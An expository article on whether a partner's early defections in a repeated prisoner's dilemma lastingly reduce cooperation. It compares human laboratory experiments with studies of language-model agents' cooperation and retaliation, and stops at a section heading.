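# How an agent's first encounter shapes its later cooperation in repeated games

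## Repeated games, in-context learning and what would count as a first-encounter effect

In a repeated game, the same players play many rounds, so each can react to what the other did before. Economists and psychologists use these games to study how cooperation between self-interested parties starts and breaks down. Some study whether a relationship recovers when a partner behaves badly at the first meeting and well ever after. The same question now arises for language-model agents, which are large language models (programs trained to continue text) that choose actions based on a prompt containing the rules and the record of past rounds.

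In a first-encounter effect, the opening moves change later behaviour more than the same moves would have at another point in the game. Poor cooperation that lasts after a bad start is not enough to show this, because several ordinary processes also produce it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), but if both defect for this reason, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3.

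Repetition can change this, since defecting in one round may reduce a player's payoff in later rounds. The size of that reduction depends on the partner's strategy. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever.

Suppose that after each round the game goes on with probability δ, and that the partner plays grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start earns 5 once and 1 a round after that, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiply both by (1 − δ), and cooperation comes out ahead when 3 > 5 − 4δ, that is, when

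δ > (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Defecting gains a player 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round, so a player who expects more than one later round does better by cooperating.

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) used other payoffs with the same threshold, (120 − 75)/(120 − 30), and had people play against a computer they knew was following grim trigger. The threshold identifies the most profitable choice but is a poor predictor of what people do. Only 2 of 100 students and 1 of 149 online workers chose optimally in every round of 24 games, and 52% of the students cooperated at least once after they had already defected, which can only lose money against grim trigger.

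Cooperating after one's own defection can be sensible against tit-for-tat, which is one reason Duffy and colleagues preferred grim trigger as a test. If δ = 0.7, a player who has just defected against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation for good earns 0 points in the next round and 3 in each round after that, an expected total of 7. Defecting forever earns an expected 3.3. Against grim trigger, returning to cooperation earns nothing, because the partner never cooperates again. Whether it is worth trying to restore cooperation after an early breakdown therefore depends on the partner's strategy, which a player often can't tell from a short record of play.

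### Early damage without any bias

Suppose two tit-for-tat players meet and one of them, A, defects by mistake in round 1 while B cooperates. In round 2, A copies B's cooperation and B copies A's defection. In round 3 they swap again. Each player's payoff alternates between 5 and 0, averaging 2.5 a round instead of 3, and without another mistake the alternation never stops. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) treats this as a standard weakness of the strategy and describes the more tolerant variants tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections at random.

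Both players here remember only the previous round, and round 1 has no special effect. A slip in round 21 lowers their scores by as much per round as a slip in round 1, but for fewer rounds. Over 30 rounds, each player loses 15 points from the early slip and 5 from the late one. A comparison of whole-game averages will therefore show that early defections "matter more", mostly because more rounds remain after them.

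Language-model agents can fall out of step in much the same way, and then do worse. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had pairs of Gemma-3-12B agents play 30 rounds, with a 10% chance in each round that the software would flip a player's chosen move. In one game without messages, the agents cooperated until one defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". After that, one agent would return to cooperation while the other retaliated, and from about round 20 both defected until the end. This is a single game, but it was not unusual, since agents with the same neutral instructions and no messages returned to cooperation after a mutual defection with a probability of only 0.09.

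### How a language-model agent learns about a partner

A person changes over thirty rounds of play, but a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, ordinarily stay fixed throughout the game, and only its prompt changes. In-context learning is a model's adjustment to examples or events in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts it with in-weights learning, which takes place during training.

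*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) uses a typical prompt. It lists the four payoffs, gives the chance of another round as 70%, and shows up to ten recent rounds, one per line, with the model's move and the opponent's. In the first round, the prompt states that there is no history yet. The model reasons in writing and ends with a line naming its move. The software then adds the result to the record and calls the model again. In this set-up, only the record of moves carries over from one round to the next.

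This has two consequences for the study of first encounters. First, an experimenter can write any history into the prompt, so the same model can face two different pasts with no trace of one in the other, which is impossible with a human subject. Second, the history length, which is the number of past rounds the agent can see, strictly limits how long a move can influence the agent directly. With a history length of ten rounds, the opponent's opening move stays in the prompt through round 11 and then drops out. If it still makes a difference in round 20, it must do so through its effect on the moves in between.

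Prompts also differ in how they describe the end of the game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), the prompt specifies ten rounds. When the last round is known, the best reply to grim trigger is to defect only in that round, so a late defection may be unrelated to how the game began.

### How much an early defection should count

We can only call a reaction to early evidence excessive if we have a standard for the right reaction. The simplest standard assumes that the partner cooperates in each round with a fixed but unknown probability, whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of that probability as equally likely. After k cooperations in n rounds, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the partner will cooperate in the next round. After two defections and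 thirty cooperations, this is 31/34, or about 0.91.

The estimate ends at 0.91 regardless of the order. If the two defections come first, it drops to 0.25 and then climbs; if they come last, it rises to 0.97 and then falls. The estimates should differ along the way, so a fair comparison has to wait until both agents have seen all the rounds.

An agent with an estimate of 0.91 need not cooperate, because defecting earns about 4.6 points a round and cooperating about 2.7 against a partner whose moves don't depend on the agent's own. By this yardstick, agents with the same goals and evidence should act alike, regardless of the order in which the evidence arrived, but they need not cooperate at any particular rate.

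It also depends on the partner being stable. If partners can change their behavior, recent moves deserve more weight, and a common method is to multiply the accumulated counts by a discount factor γ, below 1, before adding each new observation. With γ = 0.9, two defections followed by thirty cooperations give an estimate of 0.99, while thirty cooperations followed by two defections give 0.80. Changeable partners thus justify recency, extra weight on the latest evidence, and make primacy, extra weight on the earliest evidence, even harder to justify.

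In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) fitted this discounted rule to the predictions of eight small open models. The models read a run of 100 coin flips in which the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, which amounts to a memory of about 1.5 to 11 flips. Unlike partners in a game, coins can't retaliate, and much larger models may behave differently. But if anything carries over from coins to partners, we should initially expect a language-model agent to forget a bad opening too fast.

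Statisticians call evidence exchangeable when its order carries no information. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that the ideal predictor ignores the order of exchangeable evidence, but that order can matter when the source drifts or when someone chooses the data in response to earlier data. Real models only approximate this ideal. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) found that shuffling unordered examples shifts a model's predictions, largely because the network encodes each item's position. They also distinguish arbitrary order from order that is part of the task, and in a repeated game some of the order is part of the task. A partner's defection looks like retaliation if it follows one's own defection, but like treachery if it follows ten rounds of mutual cooperation. Shuffling only the partner's moves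 therefore changes what the record suggests about the partner.

### Four explanations of the same behaviour

If an agent's partner defects at the start and the agent is still defecting twenty rounds later, there are at least four possible explanations.

The agent may be following a deliberate punishing strategy. A grim-trigger player defects permanently after its partner's first defection, whether that comes early or late. Its average cooperation over the whole game still depends on the timing. If the partner defects only once in a 30-round game, grim trigger cooperates in 1 round when that defection comes in round 1 and in 20 rounds when it comes in round 20. Laboratory studies that move a breach of trust from the first rounds to later ones have to correct for this difference before they can be used to draw conclusions about first impressions.

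Alternatively, the first move may be informative because strategies open differently. In their study of reasoning traces, Tirapongprasert and colleagues used five kinds of opponent equally often: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that picks at random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Their model wasn't told this, but a player who knew it could rule out three of the five after an opening defection. The opponent would then be the constant defector with probability two-thirds and the random player with probability one-third, and the best reply to either is to defect in every remaining round. A defection in round 8, after the player's own defection in round 7, would not rule out tit-for-tat or grim trigger, because both retaliate. Such a player would therefore be right to give the first move great weight. The inference is weaker if opponents can make mistakes. If one move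 in ten is a mistake, the three strategies that normally open with cooperation still have a combined probability of about 18%.

A true order effect is a difference in behaviour caused only by the order in which the same evidence arrived. That evidence has to include whatever the agent knows about how the moves came about, because otherwise a reasonable response to an informative opening would be mistaken for bias.

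Lock-in is a state in which early events fix later behaviour because each player's reaction keeps producing evidence that supports it. The agent answers a defection with a defection, the partner does the same, and soon the visible record holds little else. A long run of mutual defection looks the same whether the partner always defects, plays grim trigger or plays tit-for-tat. Only a cooperative move would reveal tit-for-tat, and the agent has stopped making any. In the reasoning-trace study by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter model became worse at recognising a tit-for-tat partner as it gained experience, because its own moves had produced much of that experience. The average probability it gave to the right answer fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73.

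Three experiments distinguish between these explanations. In the first, the experimenter writes a finished record of 32 rounds into the prompt and asks the agent for only its next move. In the record, the agent always cooperates and the partner defects twice, either in rounds 1 and 2 or in the middle. In the second, the prompt adds that each of the partner's moves was drawn independently with a fixed probability, so the opening carries no special information. The third is a live game against a partner scripted to defect twice and then cooperate whatever the agent does.

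| Explanation | Written record, defections early or in the middle | Same record, moves known to be independent draws | Live game against the scripted partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing strategy (grim trigger) | Defects after both | Defects after both | Never returns to cooperation |
| Informative first move | Defects more after early defections | No difference | Returns once later moves outweigh the opening |
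| Order effect (primacy) | Defects more after early defections | Still defects more after early defections | Returns later than after the same defections in mid-game |
| Lock-in | No difference | No difference | Returns soon; stays stuck only with partners that react |

The comparison should be between defections at the start and defections in the middle. Defections in the last rounds would provoke retaliation from tit-for-tat or any other agent with a short memory, so comparing the start with the end would mix primacy with plain reciprocity. Because a model's choices vary between runs, the experimenter also needs to run each record many times or directly read the probabilities the model gives to its two moves.

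Agents also receive the same evidence only if the opponent's moves are fixed in advance. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tests its models against fixed strategies to rule out differences caused by an adapting opponent. This works when the opponent always makes the same move. A tit-for-tat opponent follows the same rule with every model, but its moves depend on what the model does, so two models that differ in round 1 may face quite different moves by round 5.

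In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the visible history in the middle of a game with an invented cooperative one of the same length, and cooperation recovered substantially. This shows that the content of the history was reducing cooperation. It doesn't show how the defections got there, since a model that strictly punishes defection would also cooperate again once the defection was removed from its prompt. Evidence of lock-in would also have to show that the agent's own defections provoked the ones it later reacted to.

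The explanations can also work in sequence. A slight order effect, or a reasonable suspicion about an opening move, may be just enough to trigger an agent's first retaliation, and lock-in then prolongs the defection. In a live game, the final gap in cooperation can therefore be many times larger than the bias that started it, and only the written record shows how large that bias was.

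## Two defections at the start or later: experiments with people

In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch described an imaginary person to his subjects with a list of adjectives. Those who heard the favourable adjectives first formed a better impression than those who heard the same list in reverse, so the order itself made a difference. Carney and Banaji, in *First is Best*, treat Asch's work as the beginning of research on how strongly the first quality in a description affects the overall impression. But nobody in Asch's experiment had anything at stake, and the imaginary person could do nothing in return.

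In *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008) had participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner who defected twice, either at the start or after some rounds of cooperation, and then cooperated until the end.

Two kinds of theory predicted that the early defections would do less harm than the later ones. According to rational accounts of trust, people start with none and build it through good experiences, so a partner who defects in round 1 has little trust to destroy. According to contrast theories, people judge each experience against earlier ones, so steady cooperation should look especially good after a bad opening. Primacy theories predicted the opposite, because first impressions resist later evidence. People also often begin with a good deal of trust, as when they hand money to anonymous strangers in experiments, so early defections can destroy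 it.

### The experiments

In the first experiment, 138 American undergraduates sat in private rooms and believed that they were playing another student over a network, but they were playing a program. It defected in rounds 1 and 2, rounds 6 and 7, rounds 11 and 12, or never. After the two defections it cooperated for 30 rounds, whatever the participant did. The experimenters had it defect twice because people might have thought a single defection was an accident.

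When ten rounds remained, participants learned that the game was ending. They then had less future cooperation to protect with each round, so Lount and colleagues used cooperation in these rounds to measure trust. The second experiment repeated the game with 108 students and added questions about the partner, which participants answered immediately after the two defections and every ten rounds after that.

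| Partner's defections | Cooperation in the last ten rounds, first experiment (standard deviation) | Cooperation in the last ten rounds, second experiment (standard deviation) | Partner's trustworthiness, first experiment (1–7) | Impression of partner, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 0.69 (0.41) | 0.61 (0.45) | 4.57 | 4.14 |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 0.77 (0.37) | 0.82 (0.30) | 5.19 | 4.57 |
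| Rounds 11 and 12 | 0.92 (0.15) | 0.86 (0.19) | 5.07 | 4.84 |
| None | 0.88 (0.22) | 0.83 (0.33) | 6.28 | 5.43 |

In both experiments, people cooperated much less at the end if their partner had defected immediately than if it had defected in rounds 11 and 12. That contradicts the rational and contrast accounts, at least for these students. The results were less consistent for people whose partner defected in rounds 6 and 7. In the first experiment this group did not differ reliably from the immediate-breach group, while in the second it cooperated about as much as the late-breach group. Lount and colleagues suggest that five cooperative rounds may be enough to soften the effect of a breach, but only their second experiment supports this.

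The gap is not an artefact of averaging over whole games, because every breach was followed by 30 rounds and the comparison uses only the last ten. Mutual retaliation can't explain the gap either, because the partner kept cooperating however often the participant defected. Most people also weren't playing grim trigger, because the late breach would then have ended their cooperation too.

### Did the groups have the same evidence?

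The two groups had slightly different evidence about their partners. By the end, the immediate-breach group had seen 30 cooperative moves and two defections, and the late-breach group had seen 40 and two. With the uniform prior described earlier, the estimated probability that the partner will cooperate next is 31/34 (0.91) for the first group and 41/44 (0.93) for the second. When the last ten rounds began, the estimates were 0.88 and 0.91. If older moves count for less, with a discount factor of 0.9, both estimates end at 0.99.

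A difference of two or three points in the estimate is a poor explanation for a difference of 23 to 25 points in cooperation. The smaller difference could produce the larger one only if many people's thresholds for cooperating happened to lie in that narrow gap.

Still, besides adding evidence, ten rounds of mutual cooperation may create a habit or a sense that the partner deserves a second chance. The experiments can't separate the harm of a bad start from the protection of a good one, because the immediate-breach group had no good period before the defections. A useful extra group would have seen two defections followed by 40 cooperative moves. It would have had the same total evidence as the late-breach group and ten more rounds to recover. If people in that group still cooperated less, the difference would be hard to explain without an order effect.

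Lount and colleagues excluded 14 participants from the first experiment and 20 from the second because they had defected in round 1, or just before or during the breach, and so might have taken the partner's defections as a reply to their own. This rule could also have biased the comparison in favour of the late-breach group, since someone inclined to defect now and then had ten rounds in which to do so before a late breach and none before an immediate one. But the excluded participants were spread evenly over the groups, and Lount and colleagues report that leaving them out made no substantial difference to the results.

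### Most people recovered, and some never did

Cooperation averaged 0.69 over the last ten rounds, but the standard deviation of individual averages was 0.41, which makes it very unlikely that a typical person cooperated in about seven of those rounds. If everyone had cooperated with probability 0.69 in each round, independently of the other rounds, the standard deviation would have been about 0.15. The highest possible value with this mean is √(0.69 × 0.31), or about 0.46, which would require every person to cooperate either always or never.

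So the group must have been sharply divided. Something like two-thirds of the people cooperated almost all the time, and most of the rest hardly at all. The split was even sharper in the second experiment, where the standard deviation was 0.45 and the maximum possible was 0.49. After a late breach in the first experiment, by contrast, the mean was 0.92 and the standard deviation only 0.15, so very few people can have given up on cooperation.

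The timing of the recovery is consistent with this. Cooperation levelled off within about five rounds of the partner's return to cooperation, and sometimes sooner. People seem to have decided early whether to forgive and then stuck to their decision. If everyone had instead been slowly regaining trust, average cooperation should have kept rising. Defections at the start raised the share who decided not to forgive.

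Some of them may have kept defecting because it earned more points, not because they distrusted the partner. Anyone who retaliated after the breach soon discovered that this partner never retaliated in return. With the usual payoffs, defecting against such a partner earns 5 points a round and cooperating earns 3. If more people retaliated after an immediate breach than after a later one, more of them would have discovered this.

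Results from the group that saw no defections give some support to this explanation. In the second experiment, the group's average was 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.33, close to the maximum of 0.38 possible with that average. A minority apparently defected in most of the last ten rounds against a partner who had done them no harm. Duffy and colleagues found a similar range among people playing a computer, from some who never cooperated to others who always did. Such opportunism probably contributed to the low average after an immediate breach, but participants' opinions of their partner suggest that it was not the only cause.

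### Bad impressions lasted longer than anger

Participants in the second experiment rated how much they liked the partner, how moral and intelligent the partner seemed, and how angry they felt. Right after the breach, anger was highest in the immediate-breach group, at 4.83 on a seven-point scale, compared with just under 4 in the two later-breach groups and 1.57 without a breach. These differences faded over the following rounds, and anger predicted later cooperation only weakly (a correlation of −0.19 right after the breach and about −0.05 later).

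Impressions predicted it better. Lount and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which checks how much a difference between groups shrinks after adjusting for a third variable. Adjusting for impressions reduced the standardised coefficient for a late rather than an immediate breach from 0.31 to 0.18, which was no longer statistically significant. They describe this as complete mediation, but more than half of the original coefficient remained, and with 108 people an effect of that size can easily miss significance. In the first experiment, where the ratings came after the game, adjusting for trustworthiness reduced the same coefficient only from 0.37 to 0.31.

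The analysis also can't show that the bad impression caused the defections, because nobody changed people's impressions while keeping the partner's moves the same. A person who is quick to judge may also be quick to stop cooperating.

The harsh impression was reasonable when people formed it. Just after the breach, the immediate-breach group had seen only two moves, both defections, which gives an estimated probability of 1/4 that the partner would cooperate next. The late-breach group had seen ten cooperative moves out of twelve, which gives 11/14, or 0.79. Any bias could only have come later, if people adjusted their estimates too slowly.

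After 20 cooperative rounds, the immediate-breach group's average rating had risen to 4.83, compared with 5.27 after a late breach and 5.37 after none. The difference between the two breach groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), yet their cooperation differed by 25 percentage points in the next ten rounds. Some people may have stopped cooperating while their low opinion was justified and not reconsidered when their opinion improved.

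### The last round

Lount and colleagues consider cooperation in the last round the clearest sign of trust, because the partner cannot reward it later. On this measure, an immediate breach did no more damage than a late one. In the first experiment, 53% of the immediate-breach group cooperated in the last round, compared with 49% of the late-breach group and 62% of the no-breach group. The reported test statistics are consistent with counts of 17 of 32 people, 25 of 51 and 18 of 29. None of the three breach groups differed reliably from the no-breach group in either experiment.

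The figures look odd next to the results for the last ten rounds, but the split could explain them. If about ten of the 32 people in the immediate-breach group had stopped cooperating for good, most of the 17 who cooperated in the last round were among the other 22. The share of recovered people who cooperated in that round would then be around three-quarters, higher than the share in the late-breach group. With such small numbers, though, the difference could be chance.

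Lount and colleagues pooled both experiments and all three kinds of breach, and found less cooperation in the last round than in the groups without a breach. They conclude that any breach leaves some distrust. The evidence for this is thin (z = 1.74). Their p-value of 0.04 is one-sided. They had not predicted the effect, so a two-sided test is more suitable, and it gives 0.08. The test also compares a breach with no breach, so it doesn't show whether early breaches are worse.

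In an Ohio State University press release, Lount said that after a bad start "the relationship may never be completely right again". That was true of a sizeable minority of his participants. Within a few rounds, most of the others were again cooperating with the stranger who had twice taken advantage of them.

### What people expected at the start

Before the game, every participant read a tutorial on the benefits of cooperating in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The researchers wanted the tutorial to make participants open cooperatively, and earlier work had shown that it also led people to expect cooperation, so an opening defection was a surprise. Participants may also have learned more from it than usual if they assumed their partner had read the same text and defected anyway.

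Lount and colleagues concede in a note that it may seem strange to call a defection in round 1 a breach of trust. They defend the term by noting that Americans tend to trust strangers. If so, the result should be weaker, or reversed, among people who trust strangers less.

Kuwabara, Vogt and colleagues (2014) compared American and Japanese participants in *Trust, Cohesion, and Cooperation After Early Versus Late Trust Violations*. Early violations did more harm than late ones among the Americans, but the reverse was true among the Japanese. Differences in generalised trust, meaning trust in people at large, helped explain the pattern.

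This is the best evidence that the American finding was not just chance, but it is also the strongest reason not to treat that finding as a general law. It suggests that the rival theories describe different people. Someone who expects little from a stranger has little trust to lose in round 1 and may come to rely on the partner later, as the rational account describes. Someone who starts out trusting is disappointed at once by an early defection. If everyone had a fixed primacy bias, giving extra weight to the earliest evidence, the effect should not change direction between countries.

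### Breaches after a short or a long good period

Two older experiments also varied the timing of a breach, but neither put it in the first round. In *Betrayal and Reconciliation in a Two-Person Game* (1967), Komorita and Mechling compared a breach after four rounds of mutual cooperation with one after ten. People returned to cooperation more slowly after the earlier breach.

Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002), in *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, seem at first to have found the reverse. Their 225 students also read a cooperation tutorial and played against a program, which defected after 5 or 15 cooperative rounds. It kept defecting for several rounds, with a message that admitted or denied intent, and then sent an apology. In some conditions it also offered to make amends by letting the participant take the highest payoff for a round or two.

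Late breaches did make people angrier. In the long games, 40% of the players sent insulting or disparaging messages, compared with about 25% in the short games. Thirteen players in the long games accused their partner of lying, compared with three in the short games. Players in the short games more often argued about points and payoffs. Lount and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a late breach also reduced cooperation more than an early one.

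The cooperation results don't bear that out. Among participants who received an open-ended offer of amends, the effect of timing depended on what the partner had said about the breach:

| Partner's explanation | Cooperative moves in the last five rounds, early breach | Cooperative moves in the last five rounds, late breach |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted intent | 3.60 | 2.48 |
| Denied intent | 2.32 | 3.20 |

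Averaged over both explanations, the figures are about 2.9 for an early breach and 2.8 for a late one. Bottom and colleagues also report no effect of timing on cooperation when the partner offered fixed amends or only talk. After the first defection, people kept cooperating for about two rounds on average, and this number did not depend on timing alone.

An admission may have worked after an early breach because people were still unsure about the partner and a denial sounded like an excuse. After 15 good rounds, an accident was easier to believe. People can therefore interpret the same defection differently at different points in a game, even when only cooperation came before it. Bottom and colleagues also found that how angry people are doesn't always predict how much they cooperate. Lount and colleagues later found the same for anger after immediate breaches.

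The earliest breach in their experiment came after five cooperative rounds, a point at which Lount and colleagues found mixed results. The long run of defections, explanations and apologies could also easily have hidden a modest effect of timing. Their experiment is therefore not a failed replication of the later one.

### First outcomes without a partner

Part of the effect may have nothing to do with trust. Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein, in *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning* (2013), analysed the choices of 200 students who repeatedly chose between two unmarked buttons. One button always paid the same amount. The other was risky, sometimes paying more and sometimes less, but roughly the same on average. In each block of 100 choices, students whose first risky press had paid well chose the risky button 47% of the time afterwards, compared with 31% for those whose first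 risky press had paid badly. The difference was still detectable at the hundredth choice.

Standard learning models explain such choices with a running estimate of what each button is worth. After each payoff r, the estimate Q changes to

Q + α(r − Q),

where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, each new payoff moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards itself, and the influence of that payoff then shrinks by a tenth with every later press. Shteingart and colleagues could fit the students' behaviour only by assuming that the first payoff replaces the starting estimate altogether. It then enters with a weight of 1 instead of 0.1 and stays ten times as influential as it would otherwise have been.

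Even this advantage fades, and after 30 more presses of the same button, the first payoff's weight is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But people who got a bad first payoff pressed the risky button less, so they had fewer chances to find out that it was no worse than the safe one. This avoidance makes the bad payoff's effect last longer, but it doesn't fully explain the results, since the standard model already allows for it.

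In the prisoner's dilemma, people see their partner's move whether they cooperate or defect, so avoidance doesn't stop them from seeing the partner's good behaviour. Avoidance could still affect someone who learns only from their own payoffs. If the partner defects in rounds 1 and 2, this learner earns nothing from cooperating, tries defecting, and is rewarded every time. If the two defections come late, the same learner has already had ten good payoffs from cooperating and only two bad ones. Such a learner could therefore stop cooperating permanently after early defections without forming any opinion of the partner.

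Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of order in *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*. In two experiments, 382 students chose between doors that paid points. For one group, the risky doors gave the better prize 80% of the time in the first block and 20% in the third. Another group had the reverse order. In one experiment, the percentages referred to the most extreme prize instead. All the odds were then 50–50 for three more blocks, and in the last two of these the groups' choices no longer differed reliably.

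In half of the trials in each block, people saw only one door and had to open it, so everyone kept sampling every option, including those that had started badly. This may be why the early experience faded here but not in the button experiment, although a block of 80 trials is also very different from a single first outcome.

A third experiment, with 390 people, did find a lasting primacy effect. An extra door with very high and very low prizes changed people's willingness to take risks if it appeared early in the session, but had no effect if it appeared later. Ludvig and colleagues conclude that people keep updating their sense of how likely an outcome is, while the range of outcomes they see first has a lasting influence on how good or bad each one seems. A partner's tendency to cooperate is a probability, so by analogy the effect of a bad opening should fade as long as people keep getting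 evidence about the partner.

First impressions of faces also seem to give way to experience. In *Developing trust*, Yu, Saleem and Gonzalez (2014) used a repeated trust game, in which one player can give another money in the hope of getting some back. A trustworthy face raised trust at the start of the game, but later people trusted partners who had reciprocated. Unlike a defection, however, a face does not reduce the other player's earnings, and people may find it easier to revise an opinion based on looks than to forgive two defections.

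### Pairs who are left to themselves

In most real games neither player follows a script. Bottom and colleagues, citing work from the 1960s, note that pairs who play many rounds tend to settle into one of two stable states, mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes*, Santa-Barbara (1971) pooled data from several two-person games to study how a pair's earlier play relates to the state it settles into. When a pair opens with joint cooperation and keeps it up for a long time, the opening may not be the reason.

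But pairs choose their own openings, and cooperative people are more likely to cooperate both in the first round and later. Suppose that half of all players cooperate with probability 0.9 in every round, the other half cooperate with probability 0.1, and nobody reacts to earlier rounds. Of the pairs in which both players cooperate in round 1, 81% consist of two cooperative players. Mutual cooperation in round 1 is followed by mutual cooperation in about 67% of later rounds, compared with about 11% for all other pairs. The first round predicts the rest of the game well, even though in this example it has no effect on later rounds.

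Real players react to each other, so some of the link between openings and later play is probably causal, but we can't tell how much from the correlation. Lount and colleagues decided when the partner defected and assigned people to the groups at random, so they could attribute the later difference to the partner's moves. However, they gave each participant only one partner, so their results don't show whether someone who has had a bad start with one person is also suspicious of the next.

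## How language models answer a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection, whereas most of the students in Lount and colleagues' experiments went back to cooperating with a partner that had defected twice.

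The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 but tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its result is now mostly of historical interest. Its design still matters, partly because a later comparison of 25 models used the same kind of prompt.

### GPT-4 and a partner that defected once

In each prompt, Akata and colleagues gave the model the payoffs and the full record of past rounds, then asked it to choose between two options labelled F and J. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0. This makes a model give its most probable answer, so replaying a game mostly reproduces it. The evidence therefore comes from a few differently worded games, not a large sample. GPT-4 remained unforgiving when they changed the order and labels of the options and the unit of payment (points, dollars or coins).

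A grudge is only one possible reason GPT-4 kept defecting. Like the partner in Lount and colleagues' experiments, this program was easy to exploit. With the usual payoffs, defecting against it in the last nine rounds earns 45 points, and cooperating earns 27. GPT-4 couldn't have known this in round 2, but by round 4 it could have seen from the record that the program had let a defection go unpunished. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which is the most profitable response. They acknowledge that constant defection is also the equilibrium when both players know how many rounds there are.

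Testing GPT-4 against a partner that retaliates would help show whether it defects out of a grudge or to exploit its partner. Suppose the program defected in round 1 and then copied GPT-4's previous move. From round 2 onwards, GPT-4 would earn 27 points by always cooperating but only 13 by always defecting. A player that kept defecting against this partner would be giving up points to punish it.

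GPT-4 cooperated again from round 3 when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Tit-for-tat would do the same, defecting in round 2 in response to the partner's defection and cooperating in round 3 after the partner cooperates again. Akata and colleagues took the idea for this prompt from research showing that people forgive more readily when they know that others can make mistakes.

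A lone defection is weaker evidence of a partner's strategy if it could be an accident, so this result fits the explanation that GPT-4 treated the first move as informative. The extra information may also have worked as a hint to be lenient. Lock-in can't explain GPT-4's behaviour with either prompt, because the partner cooperated from round 2 on whatever GPT-4 did.

### How newer models open and retaliate

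*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models from seven developers. The models played the prisoner's dilemma against up to 13 fixed strategies, and some also played it against each other. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The paper sorts models into types by how they play towards the end of a ten-round game. Terminal cooperators often cooperate even in the last round. Strategic exploiters cooperate until the last round and then defect. Unconditional defectors defect from the start. One model of each type shows how far apart they are:

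| Model and type | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 | Cooperation after the partner cooperated | Cooperation after the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, terminal cooperator | 99–100% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, strategic exploiter | 86.9% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano, unconditional defector | under 2.7% | under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro usually open with cooperation and almost always answer a defection with a defection. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperates, so a partner's opening defection can hardly reduce its cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22.2% of rounds) than after its partner cooperated (14.3%).

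The paper uses "forgiveness" for cooperating immediately after the partner has defected. It calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because they did this less than 3% of the time, and likens them to grim trigger. But tit-for-tat never cooperates immediately after a defection either. The two strategies differ in what they do once the partner cooperates again, which the rate in the last column doesn't measure. The labels are also inconsistent, since GPT-4.1 counts as a "strict reciprocator" with a rate of 1.5%, below Gemini 3 Pro's 2.8%.

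The rate at which a model cooperates after its partner has just cooperated is weak evidence of whether it keeps punishing an earlier defection. The rate includes rounds in which the partner had defected earlier and then returned to cooperating, so a model that keeps punishing should have a lower rate. Gemini 3 Pro's rate is 77.5%. If its partners cooperated about equally often in every round, its defection in the last round alone would limit the rate to eight in nine, or 89%. Continued punishment could account for the remaining 11 points or so, but so could exploiting partners that never retaliate.

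The paper also argues that a forgiveness rate of 4 to 9%, as in most of the Claude models, prevents permanent mutual defection after a single offence. That may be true in a very long game. If two agents are both defecting and each has a 4.5% chance of cooperating in any round, it takes about 11 rounds on average for one of them to cooperate. At 9% it takes about 6. In a ten-round game, many pairs would therefore keep defecting until the end.

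These rates are rough because they pool ten cooperation games, including public goods games, and the strongest models played each combination of game and opponent only once. But the differences between types are too large to be noise.

The comparison also shows that GPT-4's behaviour is a poor guide to how its successors behave. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Over roughly the same period, cooperation in Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

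### What moves the opening move

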